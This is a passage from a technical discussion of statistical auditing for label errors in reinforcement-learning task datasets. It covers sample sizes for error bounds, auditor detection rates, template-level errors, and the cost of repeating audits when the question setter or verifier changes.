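$$(1-e)^n$$

If 3% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 4.8% chance of containing no errors. A team that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. For an error-free sample of n items, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a 1% bound requires 299 items and a 0.1% bound requires 2,995. If the sample contains one wrong label, a 1% bound requires 473 items.

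*CrossEnv* reports an audit of this size, in which the reference solutions to 100 sampled tasks all ran and received full marks. That result suggests that fewer than about 3% of the tasks have a reference solution that fails, but it doesn't put the same bound on tasks whose instructions and checks disagree. In the counterexample audit, 2 of the 101 accepted answers were wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

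These bounds cover only the errors the auditor notices. If an auditor catches 80% of wrong labels, a clean sample of 299 supports a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. An auditor who reads only the program and its output might miss a dropped condition, so the audit should begin with the question in words.

A small overall error rate can also hide a template whose labels are all wrong. If that template produces 0.5% of the items, a random sample of 299 has a 22% chance of including none of them. Since consistent errors do the most harm in reinforcement learning, a team should also check a few items from every template.

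The audit has to be repeated when the setter changes, even if the check stays the same. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct labels and 2% of wrong ones. If 90% of the setter's candidate labels are correct, about 0.2% of the accepted labels are wrong. If a new setter writes harder questions and only 40% of its candidate labels are correct, about 3% of the accepted labels are wrong.

The check may also become less accurate on new material, as AutoPyVerifier's did on another model's outputs. A stronger solver can also reduce accuracy, because rule-based comparators tend to reject more of its correct answers. Teams should sample rejected items as well as accepted ones, because an audit of accepted labels would never find correct answers that were wrongly rejected.

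Auditing 299 items at ten minutes each and $50 an hour costs about $2,500, so eight audits would cost about as much as the $20,000 verifier. Repeated audits are easiest to avoid when an interpreter computes the label directly from code, because changing the setter doesn't change how Python runs the code. If a model translates the question or judges the answer, each new setter requires a new audit sample.
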